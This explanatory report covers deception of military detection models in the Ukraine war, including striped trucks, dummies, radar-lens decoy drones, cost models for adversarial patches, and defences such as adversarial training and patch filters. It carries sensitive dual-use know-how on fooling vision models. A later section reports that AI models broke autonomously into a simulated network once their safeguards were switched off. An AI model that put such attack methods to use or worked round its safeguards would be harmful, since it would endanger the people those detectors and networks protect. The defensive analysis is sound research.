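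For *Zebra Trucks*, a June 2026 report for Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty (RFE/RL), Chapple asked specialists how the paint might work. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin said it pushes vehicles "out of distribution", meaning that they no longer look like the pictures the model trained on (repeated in UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory, *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones*, 2026). Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Royal Military Academy similarly told RFE/RL that Russian vehicles tend to share colours and markings, so a model can learn to rely on these features, and unfamiliar paint removes them.

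This is deliberate distribution shift. If the bloggers are right about the motive, a striped truck is an adversarial input. The stripes are not an adversarial patch, though, because nobody appears to have optimised them against a model, so the painters don't need a detector's weights, a stand-in model or a printer.

Broad stripes also stay visible from farther away than the fine detail in many computed patches. If each stripe were 20 centimetres wide, the simulated camera from the roof-decal tests could still distinguish light stripes from dark ones at about 140 metres. But the stripes are not optimised to lower a detector's score. A detector that relies mainly on a truck's outline or shadow might find a striped truck as easily as a plain one.

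Some effect is plausible, because random patterns also made detectors worse at finding cars and drones in digital tests by Woo and Lee and by Quaranta. Those tests used edited pictures and different detectors, so they don't show how large the effect would be for trucks on a Ukrainian road.

In an older case of the same idea, satellite images in August 2023 showed Russian bombers with car tyres laid across their wings. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said a year later that with tyres on the wings "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty" recognising a plane. Newdick treats this as confirmation that the tyres were meant to hinder such recognition. Moore's remark is an informed opinion about models in general, and it included no figures.

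Opinions on the stripes differ, with doubters on both sides. One Russian blogger thought they were unlikely to affect modern algorithms. A Ukrainian drone commander, Major Mykola Kolesnyk, said they would not stop his unit from burning the trucks, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says*. Kolesnyk has an interest in saying so, and he did not distinguish between what the software finds and what the crews find. The blogger's scepticism is more informative because it goes against the Russian side's interest.

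The most concrete objection is that stripes do not change the heat from an engine, so they would offer little protection against a drone that searches mainly with a thermal camera. Branka Marijan, a researcher at the Canadian institute Project Ploughshares, told France 24 that Ukrainian drones reportedly combine ordinary and thermal cameras.

### How long a paint scheme lasts

Humphreys expects any one design to work for only a short time before the other side adapts. Developers would have to retrain the model on thousands of pictures of striped vehicles, and then start again if the Russians changed the paint. The Brave1 spokesperson described a similar cycle, with Russian forces "continuously testing new camouflage" and Ukrainian developers adjusting their software.

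The developers may not have to wait for thousands of sightings of real striped trucks. Newdick notes that they can train models quickly in a digital environment, where they could presumably paint stripes on simulated trucks. They could even train a drone to look for stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them, and the paint would then make a truck easier to target than it was before.

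Retraining also carries a risk, Marijan warns, because a model trained too hard on one pattern may start to flag similar things, such as a logo on a civilian vehicle or a design on a building. If the painters keep inventing patterns, each new one may take developers more work to counter than it took the painters to create. Moore worried that programmers would spend a great deal of time on a fix that the next pattern would undo.

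No source gives a measurement of how long the stripes stayed effective. Within weeks, the Russians had begun disguising supply trucks as civilian vehicles, as UNITED24 Media's *Russian military hides supply trucks as civilian vehicles to evade Ukrainian drones* reports. This disguise could fool an operator as well as a model. It might mean that the stripes had failed, but the monitoring project Krymskyi Veter also linked the civilian-looking vehicles to new limits on freight traffic towards Crimea, so drones may not be the only reason for them.

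### Dummy launchers and soldiers

The dummies seen in late 2026 fool people. Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance*, published on 2 December, describes a mock launcher that Ukraine's 42nd Brigade found at a Russian position. When Russian artillery fires, Ukrainian drone operators search for the weapon responsible. They may first find a dummy left in plain view, while the real weapon sits nearby under much better cover.

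The brigade's spokesman, Oleksii Falin, gave a second example. Russian soldiers camouflaged a wrecked tank to look like the one that had been firing, and hid the working tank in a separate shelter nearby. Without the camouflage, the decoy would have been recognisable as a wreck.

Both examples come from crews who recognised the deception. A brigade can't report the dummies it mistook for real weapons, so its accounts are weak evidence of how often dummies succeed.

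*Russia 'uses dummy soldiers' to fool Ukrainian drones* (Miller, 2026) reported in November that Russian troops have also put mannequins in trenches. Its summary line mentions AI systems that could mistake a mannequin for a soldier and waste ammunition. It calls these systems Russian, probably by mistake, since the mannequins are meant to fool Ukrainian drones. This makes the article poor evidence that anyone designed the mannequins to fool a machine-learning model.

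A good dummy should also mislead a detector, and retraining the detector to recognise dummies is harder than retraining it to handle stripes. A model can learn that a striped truck is a truck, but if a dummy launcher looks the same as a real one from the drone's height, the images contain no difference for the model to learn. The defender then needs other evidence, such as heat or movement.

### Drones that carry radar lenses

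Decoys are used most in the air. Russia sends cheap drones made of foam, plastic or wood along with its Shahed attack drones. The most common are the Gerbera and the Parodiya. Many carry a Luneburg lens, a ball that focuses radar waves and returns them towards the radar, so that a small drone produces an echo like a Shahed's. An expert quoted in Ukrinform's *Enemy now using more decoy drones than Shaheds* said that crews find it hard to tell the two apart before shooting one down, especially at night. The decoys spread out the air defences and use up ammunition.

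Ukrainian industry also makes a long-range decoy, called Spectr, to exhaust Russian air defences, according to *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026).

Published estimates of the share of decoys among the drones Russia launches range from about a third to well over half. Nearly all of them come from Ukrainian military figures. RBC-Ukraine's *Russia strikes Ukraine with decoy drones* gives the military's estimate for November 2024, and Romanenko's *Ukrainian Air Force reveals tactics of Russian drone attacks on Ukraine* (2025) quotes the air force spokesman Yurii Ihnat for February 2025. For one large raid in July 2025, Censor.NET's *There were about 300 "Shaheds" today, rest are decoy UAVs* (2025) reports Ihnat's count of attack drones, and UNN's *Enemy increases number of decoy drones in night attacks on Ukraine* gives the total.

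Two organisations analysed the official data for December 2025. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, states the share of launches that were attack drones. The Institute for Science and International Security's *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* gives two hit rates from which that share can be calculated. Hits equalled 17.27 percent of all launches and 28.21 percent of attack-drone launches, so attack drones made up about 61 percent of launches (17.27 ÷ 28.21). The same institute's *Monthly Analysis Of Russian Shahed 136 Deployment Against Ukraine* covers April 2026. h.ua's *83% російських БпЛА знешкоджено за тиждень 22–28 листопада* (2026) covers 22–28 November 2026 and separates jet-powered Shaheds from everything else.

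| Period | Basis | Share of decoys |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Military's estimate | Up to 50% |
| February 2025 | Spokesman's estimate | 50% |
| 9 July 2025 | 728 drones, just over 300 of them Shaheds | About 58% |
| December 2025 | Two analyses of 5,131 launches | 38–39% |
| April 2026 | 6,583 launches, 4,335 of them attack drones | About 34% |
| 22–28 November 2026 | Over 1,900 launches, 1,126 of them jet Shaheds | At most about 41% |

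The figures mostly agree when put in order of date. Decoys made up about half of launches until early 2025 and between a third and two fifths from the end of that year. The July figure is for a single night, and raids vary. Ihnat introduced it with the words "let's ease the tension a little bit", so he had a reason to stress how many of the drones were harmless. Ukrinform's undated interview with him, *Russians use about 60% of Shahed drones, 40% of decoy drones*, gives a figure that fits the later period. The November 2026 figure is an upper limit, because the non-jet drones included ordinary Shaheds as well as decoys.

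The word "decoy" has also become less exact. RBC-Ukraine's *Russian Gerbera drones take new role* reports that a Gerbera can carry a warhead, locate air defences and record where other drones hit. Rushton's *Russia adapts decoy drone for one-way attacks* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Ukrainian military intelligence described a Gerbera-2 with a 25-kilogram warhead. The Kyiv Independent says that roughly 40 percent of launches are decoys and that a growing share of these carry small warheads, so defenders can't tell in real time which are harmless. Arming some decoys keeps the unarmed ones useful, because defenders can't safely ignore any drone that looks like a Gerbera.

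None of these counts measures how much the decoys help. The Institute for Science and International Security found that hits rose from 2–3 percent of all launches in January and February 2025 to 17 percent in December, while the decoys' share fell, so something else must have driven most of the rise. Interception rates are just as hard to interpret. *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that Ukraine stopped 77 percent of the jet Shaheds and 91 percent of the other drones in the last week of November 2026. That 91 percent includes unarmed decoys, which serve their purpose when a crew fires a missile at them.

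### Hiding and flooding

The stripes painted on trucks are meant to make the other side miss a real target, whereas the foam drones are meant to make them detect a false target and use an interceptor or a person's time on it.

Suppose Russia launches 120 armed drones and Ukraine has enough ammunition to stop 150, so it can stop them all. If Russia adds 80 decoys that look the same on radar, Ukraine can stop only 150 of the 200. Crews who choose targets at random would then stop about 90 of the armed drones and let about 30 through. The same arithmetic applies to an analyst who can check 150 detections in a shift but receives 200.

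Flooding a detector with dummies is less demanding per object than hiding real vehicles. A hidden truck has to score below the detector's threshold in nearly every frame, whereas a dummy only has to score above it long enough for someone to act. Flooding can also help to hide real targets if false alarms lead the defenders to raise the threshold, or if an operator who has just found a dummy launcher stops looking for the real one.

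Laboratory work has nevertheless concentrated on hiding. Most of the patch experiments described earlier counted missed people, cars or drones, though RAND's overhead patches produced false detections. Researchers have probably favoured hiding because it is easier to measure. Public image datasets come with labels for the real objects, so a researcher with one computer can count how many a detector misses. The harm from a false alarm depends on how many analysts are on duty, how long each check takes and how much ammunition is left, and image datasets don't include that information.

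### Maurin's proposal to deceive the whole chain

Édouard Maurin served in a Ukrainian command post at Pokrovsk and later founded Fog Defence, a company that develops decoys. His article, published by War on the Rocks in October 2026, opens with a fake radio call he made in January 2025, when his unit did not know who held a trench. Maurin pretended on the radio to be inside it and asked for help. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two Russian soldiers coming out of a bunker to check, with an apparent prisoner. The Ukrainians learned who held the trench from a call that cost almost nothing.

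Maurin argues that concealment no longer protects troops who have to move, because drones watch the ground so closely. He wants armies to aim deception at the enemy commander and at the whole automated chain of sensing, classification and decision, including the speed at which it produces decisions. He also wants every level from section to corps to follow one plan. This makes sense against sensor fusion, because a dummy command post with no radio traffic might fool a camera but still get a low combined score. Maurin has a commercial interest in this argument, because he sells Fog Defence's products, which imitate the signals of military units.

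Maurin argues that a new kind of fake signal may work during a "window of first exposure", but that a model trained on confirmed examples will recognise it. Humphreys makes the same point about paint. Maurin adds that a decoy the system rejects may still use up an analyst's attention or some of the classifier's capacity.

The claim about attention is more convincing than the one about capacity. A computer can discard another false object in a fraction of a second, so a decoy barely burdens the defender unless a person has to look at it or a crew has to fire at it. More automation could therefore make flooding less effective, provided the model can tell decoys from real targets.

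Maurin saw people react to a fake call, but writes that the effect on automated classifiers is "my proposal, not an observed result". He also concedes that not every targeting chain is automated.

### Vehicles under trees, and what the reports leave out

By contrast, some reports suggest that models can detect targets concealed from people. The Russian claim that a drone found a vehicle under trees, which Lenta.ru took from the Telegram channel Военная хроника ("Military Chronicle"), rests on footage of a strike on a Humvee carrying a rocket launcher. The channel concludes that trees may hide a target from human eyes but no longer from "smart optics". One strike is weak evidence for this. The channel has no footage of vehicles that drones flew past without detecting, and the video does not rule out that someone had told the drone where to look.

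The reports on stripes and dummies have the same gap. A strike video shows a truck that a drone found, and a photograph on social media shows a truck that had survived until then. Neither shows how many trucks drove the same road, or what share of them drones would have found without the paint. The motives for painting the stripes are also uncertain, because the explanations in these reports come from bloggers and foreign specialists rather than the units that painted them.

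Both armies have reasons to mislead about the paint. Ukraine gains if Russian crews waste time on useless paint or give up paint that works. Russia gains if its soldiers believe their trucks are protected, and if Ukrainian developers spend weeks on a pattern that few trucks have.

A fair test would compare striped and plain trucks on similar roads, in similar light, with the same detector. It would need about 80 trucks of each kind to distinguish a detection rate of 80 percent from one of 60 percent with reasonable confidence. Ukrainian developers could probably run the test by applying a detector built before the stripes appeared to footage they already have. They have little reason to publish the results, because the Russians could use them to decide whether to keep painting stripes.

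## Cost estimates: what an attack costs and what it costs the defender

Paint and foam drones are cheap to make, but a cheap method that seldom works can cost more per success than an expensive one that works often. So can a method that the other side counters within a week. Suppose an attacker spends *F* on developing a method and *c* on each use. Each use works with probability *p*, and the method lasts for *N* uses before the other side adapts. The attacker spends *F* + *N* × *c* altogether and can expect *N* × *p* successes, so one success costs

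(*F*/*N* + *c*) ÷ *p*

In an invented example, a printed pattern that hides trucks costs $20,000 to develop and $200 per use, and it works 20 percent of the time. If the pattern lasts for 50 uses, development adds $400 to each use, and one success costs ($400 + $200) ÷ 0.2 = $3,000. If it lasts for only five uses, one success costs ($4,000 + $200) ÷ 0.2 = $21,000. A plain measure such as netting might need no development, cost $500 per use and work 30 percent of the time. One success would cost about $1,700, however long the netting lasts.

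| Printed pattern (invented figures) | Cost per success, 50 uses | Cost per success, 5 uses |
|---|---|---|
| As above | $3,000 | $21,000 |
| Free materials | $2,000 | $20,000 |
| Twice as reliable | $1,500 | $10,500 |

Doubling the pattern's reliability saves more than free paper and ink would, but a short shelf life adds more cost than either change saves. With these figures, the pattern is cheaper than netting only if it lasts for more than 150 uses.

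The number of uses depends on the size of the attacker's fleet and how fast the defender adapts. If adaptation takes 14 days, an attacker with two trucks that each make one trip a day gets 28 uses and pays about $4,600 per success. An army with 200 trucks gets 2,800 uses and pays about $1,040 per success, although so many patterned trucks would probably attract attention sooner. Development costs therefore matter most for a low-budget attacker, who has few vehicles to spread them over.

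An average also does not show the risk of getting nothing. If each of five uses has a one-in-five chance of working, there is a 33 percent chance that all five fail and the whole $21,000 is lost.

The probability *p* should count only successes the attacker would not have had anyway. A plain sheet of paper also hides some trucks and costs the same $200 to print. In simulated tests by Shrestha and colleagues, computed decals hid at most 2.6 percentage points more vehicles from ordinary detectors than an ordinary design of the same size. Development would add $400 to each of 50 uses, so if the 2.6-point gain held outdoors, each additional hidden truck would cost 400 ÷ 0.026, or about $15,400.

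### Decoys and interceptors

The clearest public prices are for decoy drones and the weapons that shoot them down. Maurin puts Russia's foam and wooden decoys at less than $10,000 each. A Western surface-to-air interceptor costs several hundred thousand to several million dollars, while the Sting, a Ukrainian interceptor drone made by Wild Hornets, costs $2,500.

Suppose Russia launches 100 drones, 40 of them decoys, close to the share in recent months. Ukraine cannot tell which are decoys, so it fires one interceptor at each drone, and every interceptor hits. The decoys cost Russia at most $400,000. Shooting them down costs Ukraine $20 million if it uses missiles at $500,000 each, but only $100,000 if it uses Stings, a quarter of the decoys' maximum cost to Russia.

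Interceptor drones also miss. If only one Sting in four hits, Ukraine needs four on average to bring down a $10,000 decoy, and the two sides spend the same. If the decoy costs $5,000, they spend the same when half the Stings hit. Maurin gives only an upper limit for the decoy's price and no hit rate for the Sting, so it is uncertain which side spends less. Decoys are so much cheaper than expensive missiles that they would keep their cost advantage even if the price estimates were far off. A $10,000 decoy costs the defender more on average than the attacker if it has more than a 2 percent chance of drawing a $500,000 missile.

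Maurin proposes two tests of whether a decoy is profitable. The first is whether the enemy spends more engaging it than the deceiver spent making it, and the second is whether it gives the deceiver more freedom of action. A decoy can fail the first test and pass the second. If a crew sends its last ready Sting after a foam decoy and an armed drone gets through behind it, the damage may far exceed the price of either drone. Missiles are also scarce, and an army that has run out of them can't always buy more in time.

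These prices come from one author, who sells decoys. Decoys have the best-documented prices of any form of deception in the war, but they fool radar crews whether or not a model is involved, so their prices are a poor guide to the cost of misleading a trained model.

### What a computed attack costs

Making a patch requires little equipment. Woo and Lee ran all their experiments on one workstation with a GeForce RTX 4070, a consumer gaming graphics card, and printed the patches for their outdoor results on ordinary coated paper. Altering sound also takes little computing. When Zhang and colleagues tested the attack that makes transcription software write the wrong words, each second of speech took about a minute to process, so a 20-second message would need about 20 minutes.

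Woo and Lee assumed full knowledge of the detector, so they avoided the largest expense, which is getting that knowledge. An opponent would have to capture a drone and extract its model, steal the weights, or build a stand-in. Building a stand-in requires collecting and labelling pictures, which Zhang and colleagues count among the attacker's extra burdens but do not price. The opponent would also need people who can make a pattern work outdoors, and repeated trials with a vehicle and a drone.

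No public figures appear to exist for these items, or for painting a truck in stripes, building a dummy launcher or inserting a backdoor into a military detector. Putting poisoned pictures on the web may cost very little, but that doesn't include the cost of getting an army to train on them. The most important missing values are *p* and *N*, because without them even an exact price for the paint would not give the cost of one hidden truck.

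### The defender's bill

Wasted interceptors are the defender's easiest loss to price, but false detections also take up reviewers' time. In Zhang and colleagues' scenario, models search data from several sensors and people review every positive detection. An opponent who produces enough false detections can keep the reviewers busy until the defender abandons the models.

Wages are a small part of this cost. If a reviewer earns $40 an hour and needs a minute for each detection, 1,000 false detections cost about $670. The delay is more serious. If 70 detections arrive each hour and the reviewer can check only 60, the backlog grows by ten an hour. After six hours, 60 detections are waiting and a new one has to wait an hour, by which time a mobile launcher may have fired and left.

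Zhang and colleagues note that false detections give the defender examples to train on immediately. An attacker who floods a detector with identical dummies therefore also supplies images that could train the model to reject them, provided the defender recognises the dummies as decoys and they look different from real targets to at least one sensor.

Retraining requires new labelled pictures, computing time and a check that the new model hasn't become worse at its ordinary work. Redeployment means installing the new model on every drone and sensor station that runs the old one. A surveillance centre with a few large computers can do this quickly, but an army with thousands of small drones in storage and at the front may have to update them in batches, and some will fly with the old model in the meantime. There are no public prices for either step in a military programme.

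The cost of lost trust is even harder to estimate. Operators who stop trusting a detector also lose its help with real targets, and an attacker may be able to cause this without a working attack. The Bundeswehr temporarily grounded all its Quantum Systems drones, although a check had reportedly caught the false update. A few trucks painted with strange stripes could similarly make operators doubt a detector, even if it finds striped trucks well. Zhang and colleagues suggest that armies can deal with distrust by changing tactics and procedures, but expect retraining people to take weeks.

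### Why noticing an attack can take longer than fixing it

Zhang and colleagues compare attacks on models with the radio and radar contest of the Second World War, in which each side kept finding ways to defeat the other's equipment. The side that was quicker to recognise, withdraw and replace a defeated system had the advantage. They divide the response to an attack on a model into similar steps.

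| Step | Time, as estimated by Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Notice that someone is misleading the model | Highly variable |
| Develop a software fix, countermeasure or new tactics | Days to weeks |
| Send out a software update | Hours |
| Train personnel | Weeks |

They consider it "often trivial" to protect a model against one particular attack once the defender knows about it. How long the defender takes to discover an attack depends on luck, how often people check the model's output and whether statistical alarms pick up a change. Attacks that hide things are the hardest to notice, because a successful one produces no detection for anyone to review.

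In an invented example, a surveillance system processes 10,000 scenes a day, and people check a random 1 percent of those in which the model found nothing. If one such scene in 1,000 contains a truck hidden by a pattern, they find a hidden truck every ten days on average. One missed truck looks like an ordinary error, so they need to see five before they recognise the pattern as the cause, which takes 50 days. If a fix then takes 14 days, the pattern works for 64 days. Halving the time for the fix would cut this to 57 days, and checking twice as many scenes would cut it to 39.

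Anyone who sees a truck with zebra stripes can tell that something is odd about it, which fits the expectation among the specialists Chapple interviewed that the stripes will not work for long. A computed patch is also conspicuous, but only to someone who looks at the picture. Patterns will probably work longest if they fool the model in footage nobody watches, and there will be more such footage as automation increases.

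The estimate for the fix is probably too optimistic for small drones. Zhang and colleagues were considering surveillance systems whose software the defender can update centrally, and they judged the times rather than measuring them. Their claim also covers only the attack that the defender has found. For example, they tested their retrained radar model only on vehicles with centred reflectors. If the attacker needs a day of painting to change the pattern and the defender needs two weeks of retraining after each change, the defender can fix every attack and still spend most of its time without a fix for the current pattern.

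### Do cheaper methods beat adversarial ones?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that "there are often less expensive, more practical, and more effective" ways to hide from a model than attacks computed against it. Their best evidence is the speech test described earlier, in which ordinary static and a lower sampling rate did more damage than the sophisticated attack. Neither method needs knowledge of the model, and both need almost no development, so in this test they were better on every term in the cost formula except perhaps shelf life.

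A more general argument also supports the claim. A pattern that fools only a model stops working once a person looks at the screen, while smoke, a net or a convincing dummy can deceive both. Zhang and colleagues apply this to radar. A transmitter can mislead both the analyst and the software by adding false objects or noise to the radar picture, and they see no reason for an opponent to settle for noise that misleads only the software. They add that such transmitters need very accurate tracking of the radar, so this alternative is not necessarily cheap.

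Wartime practice supports the same conclusion. Russian units have used stripes, tyres, mannequins and dummy launchers, and there is no confirmed case of a computed patch on a vehicle in the war. This is only moderate evidence, because a patch that worked might go unnoticed. Still, soldiers have strong reasons to try whatever works, since their lives can depend on hiding a truck, and they have mostly chosen methods that a workshop can produce in an afternoon.

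The speech test itself gives reasons to doubt the claim. The sophisticated attack was tested on a task it was not designed for, and it might have kept working longer than the crude ones because it was harder to detect. The study compares how well the methods worked but not what they cost. It also omits decoys, the form of deception with the strongest evidence of a cost advantage.

In some later experiments, the crude method clearly did worse. Gazit and colleagues' crafted radio signal was far more effective than plain noise in digital tests, and Xie and colleagues' computed umbrella pattern misled consumer drones that a plain black umbrella did not affect. In both cases the attacker wanted the model to make a particular error and had little power or space to work with. The claim is most convincing for hiding a truck from an overhead camera, because a net can cover the whole truck.

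The comparison also treats the two kinds of method as alternatives, but an army could combine them. If it is going to paint its trucks anyway, a computed design adds only the development cost. Spread over 1,000 trucks, a development cost of $20,000 is $20 a truck. If a truck is worth $50,000, the design recovers its cost by saving one additional truck in 2,500. For a group with five trucks, the development cost is $4,000 a truck, and the design has to save eight more trucks in every hundred. Even a weak pattern could therefore be worth computing for a large army, while a low-budget adversary would do better to buy nets.

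### Whether AI agents make skill cheaper

Most of the development cost in these examples is skilled people's time. If AI agents could do that work for a tenth of the price, *F* would fall from $20,000 to $2,000. With 50 uses of the invented pattern, each success would then cost an average of $1,200 instead of $3,000. With five uses, it would cost $3,000 instead of $21,000. The pattern would become cheaper than netting after 15 uses instead of 150. Cheaper skilled work would help most with short-lived attacks, because an attacker could afford to replace a pattern as soon as the defender adapted to it.

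Recent evidence on the price of skill comes from computer networks. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a test in which AI models tried to break into a simulated company network without human help. The network had stronger security than the institute's earlier test networks, and the institute had not planted a way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra got in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

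*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Almost any attacker could afford skilled work at these prices. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its networks before.

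However, that attacker could not simply buy the same thing, because the institute had switched off the safeguards that normally limit help with hacking. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), OpenAI released the model with tighter safeguards and keeps a more permissive version for approved security users. The network had automated defences but no security team watching and responding. A setup error also gave the models more access than intended at the start, as if an attacker already had a foothold. Even so, the institute regards the result as a minimum for what the models can do.

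A low-budget adversary may be more likely to use models with downloadable weights, since nobody can enforce safeguards on them. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that an earlier analysis by the AI Security Institute found these models four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking ability, and much cheaper to run. The institute cautioned that this finding did not predict whether open models would match the more recent jumps in ability.

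Attackers already use such tools. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers combine software written for red teams (groups authorised to attack a system to find its weaknesses) with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The tools search exhaustively, learn from failures and cost little to run at scale.

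The centre also said that none of the weaknesses these attackers exploit are new, and that a typical attacker could already get everything their tools offer. Ordinary good practice would prevent nearly all the attacks, and for now they are noisy enough to detect easily. The warning is therefore good evidence that attacks on networks have become cheaper and faster, but not that AI lets unskilled attackers do things they previously could not.

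Neither source measures attacks on a drone's model. An AI agent attacking a network can try something, read the error message and try again within seconds, and it can tell when it has got in. Someone who hides a truck under a pattern gets no such feedback from the enemy's drone. The obstacles in the outdoor trials were distance, viewing angle, scale and ignorance of the target model. An agent can write the program that computes a patch, but researchers have already published such programs. The agent also cannot make a camera at 120 metres record more detail. AI agents will probably lower *F* well before they raise *p*.

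The network test is more relevant to theft and tampering. A drone maker's computers resemble the simulated company more closely than a truck on a road does, and hackers have already broken into one maker's update server. A cheaper break-in could let an attacker replace a detector or steal its weights, which are the most expensive thing needed to compute a patch. The attacker would still have to get past a security team, which Zero Energy did not have, and then use the stolen weights to make something that works outdoors.

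In a direct test, researchers would give an agent a fixed budget and a public detector, and print the pattern it designed. They would then use a drone running a different detector to film trucks with that pattern and trucks with a plain sheet of the same size. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

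## Defences under test, from patch filters to red teams

A defender can train a model to withstand attacks, clean up each picture before the model processes it, or compare the model's output with other frames and sensors. These measures canonly be used by accepting lower accuracy on ordinary images, more computing time or more work for people. On a small drone, computing time is often the tightest limit. A detector that handles 30 frames a second has 33 milliseconds for each, so a defence that doubles the work halves the frame rate unless the board has spare capacity.

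### Training on attacked pictures

Adversarial training adds attacked pictures with correct labels to the training data. In its full form, the program looks for the weights *w* that minimise

average over pictures of [highest *L*(*f*(*x* with *P*; *w*), *y*) over all allowed patches *P*]

In adversarial training, the program must find the most harmful patch for each picture before adjusting the model's weights to resist it. *IPG* (2025) explains that this is impractical for detectors because objects can appear anywhere in a picture, which leaves too many possible patch positions to compute a new patch at every step. Developers can use a few ready-made patches instead, but the model may then resist only patches like those.

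*Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* tested repeated rounds of attack and defence. The researchers computed a patch against YOLOv10, retrained the detector with that patch on about a quarter of the people in the pictures, computed a new patch against the retrained detector, and continued for five rounds. Ordinary accuracy hardly changed, with average precision between 0.58 and 0.59. In the simplest version of the test, patches from later rounds did more damage on average than those from the first. Detectors trained only on the newest patches could also become worse at resisting the previous round's, which keeping all the old patches in the training set avoided. The researchers conclude that adversarial training alone is not enough.

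The best recent result on aerial pictures comes from *ARMOR*, which uses a simpler method. It puts patches of random colours on the cars in the training pictures instead of searching for the worst patch. It also blacks out everything outside the hand-drawn boxes around the cars, so the detector has to rely on the car instead of its surroundings. A detector trained this way starts to report anything that isn't black, so a final training stage mixes the original pictures back in.

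The researchers used the side-street pictures and the type of roof patch from Du and colleagues' trial. The table gives the detector's average confidence that it had detected a car.

| Test | Ordinary fine-tuning | *ARMOR* |
|---|---|---|
| Side street, no patch | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Digital patch computed against the public starting model | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| Digital patch computed against the fine-tuned or defended detector | 0.14 | 0.62 |
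| Printed patch on a real car | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| Moving model cars, no patch | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Moving model cars, printed patch | 0.23 | 0.59 |

Confidence in the third test varied around its average with a standard deviation of 0.20, so if the scores follow a bell curve, the detector would still miss about a quarter of the cars at a threshold of 0.5. The strongest of several attacks on the defended detector cut its average confidence to 0.48, which would hide roughly half the cars. The researchers printed only the patch computed against the starting model, so the physical result applies only to an attacker who did not know about the defence.

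In footage from a drone flying over a car park, the defended detector averaged 0.90 without a patch and 0.71 with a digital patch computed against it. Ordinary fine-tuning gave 0.94 without a patch and 0.43 with one. A much smaller detector, only 5 megabytes in size, also benefited. The method suits small drones because all the extra work happens during training, which needed fewer than 1,000 labelled pictures.

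The defence's main drawback appears when the pictures differ from the training set. On moving model cars without a patch, it lowered average confidence from 0.95 to 0.65, because it had taught the detector to rely on the cars' appearance, which motion blur changed. An army that flies over unfamiliar ground could lose more from this drop in confidence than it gains against patches.

### Finding and removing patches

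A patch filter checks each picture before it reaches the detector. Some filters look for sharp colour changes or dense, irregular detail, which are common in computed patches. Others are models trained to outline patches. The filter then blurs, blanks or repaints the suspicious area.

Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, compared nine filters on photographs of pedestrians, using 13 kinds of attack and 11 detectors. Average precision for the attacked people was 31 without a filter, 77 with NutNet, the best filter, and 76 with PAD, the slow method from TNO's poisoning tests. PAD took about 30 seconds per picture and NutNet about 70 milliseconds. At 30 frames a second, NutNet's time is about twice what is available for each frame, not counting the time the detector needs.

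Filters did little against patches that look like ordinary pictures, such as a dog or a cartoon. But those patches were weak attacks, and average precision stayed above 70 even without a filter. In phone photographs of printed patches, PAD sometimes mistook people for patches and removed them, so the filter itself can hide a target.

PAD did much worse from the air. In the *ARMOR* tests, PAD and the other existing defences left the average confidence for patched cars at 0.48 or lower, even though the attacker had computed the patch without knowing about the defences. In one picture, PAD found only one of two patches. *ARMOR* suggests that places such as construction sites may make patches harder to spot from above.

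Pathak, Shrestha and AlMahmoud (2024) built a lighter filter for drones, described in *Model Agnostic Defense against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Object Detection*. They pasted pieces of ordinary texture onto vehicles in drone photographs and trained an autoencoder to repaint the hidden parts. The filter has only 1.2 million weights and added about 4 percent to the processing time. Across seven detectors, it reduced the average attack success rate from 84 to 59 percent.

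Without the filter, random patches of the same size hid 55 percent of the vehicles. Much of the attack's remaining effect after filtering may therefore have come from the patches covering the vehicles, which a filter can only partly undo by guessing what is underneath. The attacker in these tests did not know about the filter, and the only physical test used toy cars. Pathak and colleagues warn that patterns unlike the textures used in training would probably get past the filter.

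### What a certified defence guarantees

A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof about a particular picture. For a model *f* that names a picture's subject, a certificate for picture *x* and patch width *s* means that

*f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) for every picture *x*′ that differs from *x* only inside one square of width *s*

The proof covers every patch pattern and position, including untested ones. Some methods guarantee only a warning that the picture may contain a patch, not the right answer. A common approach is to blank out part of the picture, run the model, move the blank area and repeat. If the patch is no larger than assumed, the blank area covers it completely in at least one of the pictures.

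Tests of patch defences assume small patches. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) follows the usual practice of testing everyday photographs with a patch 32 pixels wide, which covers about 2 percent of a picture 224 pixels wide. *MRCert* (2026) uses patches of 16 and 32 pixels. When the subject fills most of the picture, a patch this size leaves nearly all of the subject visible.

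In an aerial picture 640 pixels wide, a patch covering 2 percent of the image would be about 90 pixels across. The median object in the VisDrone photographs is 34 pixels across, so the patch would hide a typical vehicle completely, and no method can detect a completely hidden vehicle. A useful guarantee for drones would have to apply to patches that hide only part of a vehicle, and the detector would have to recognise the vehicle from the part still visible.

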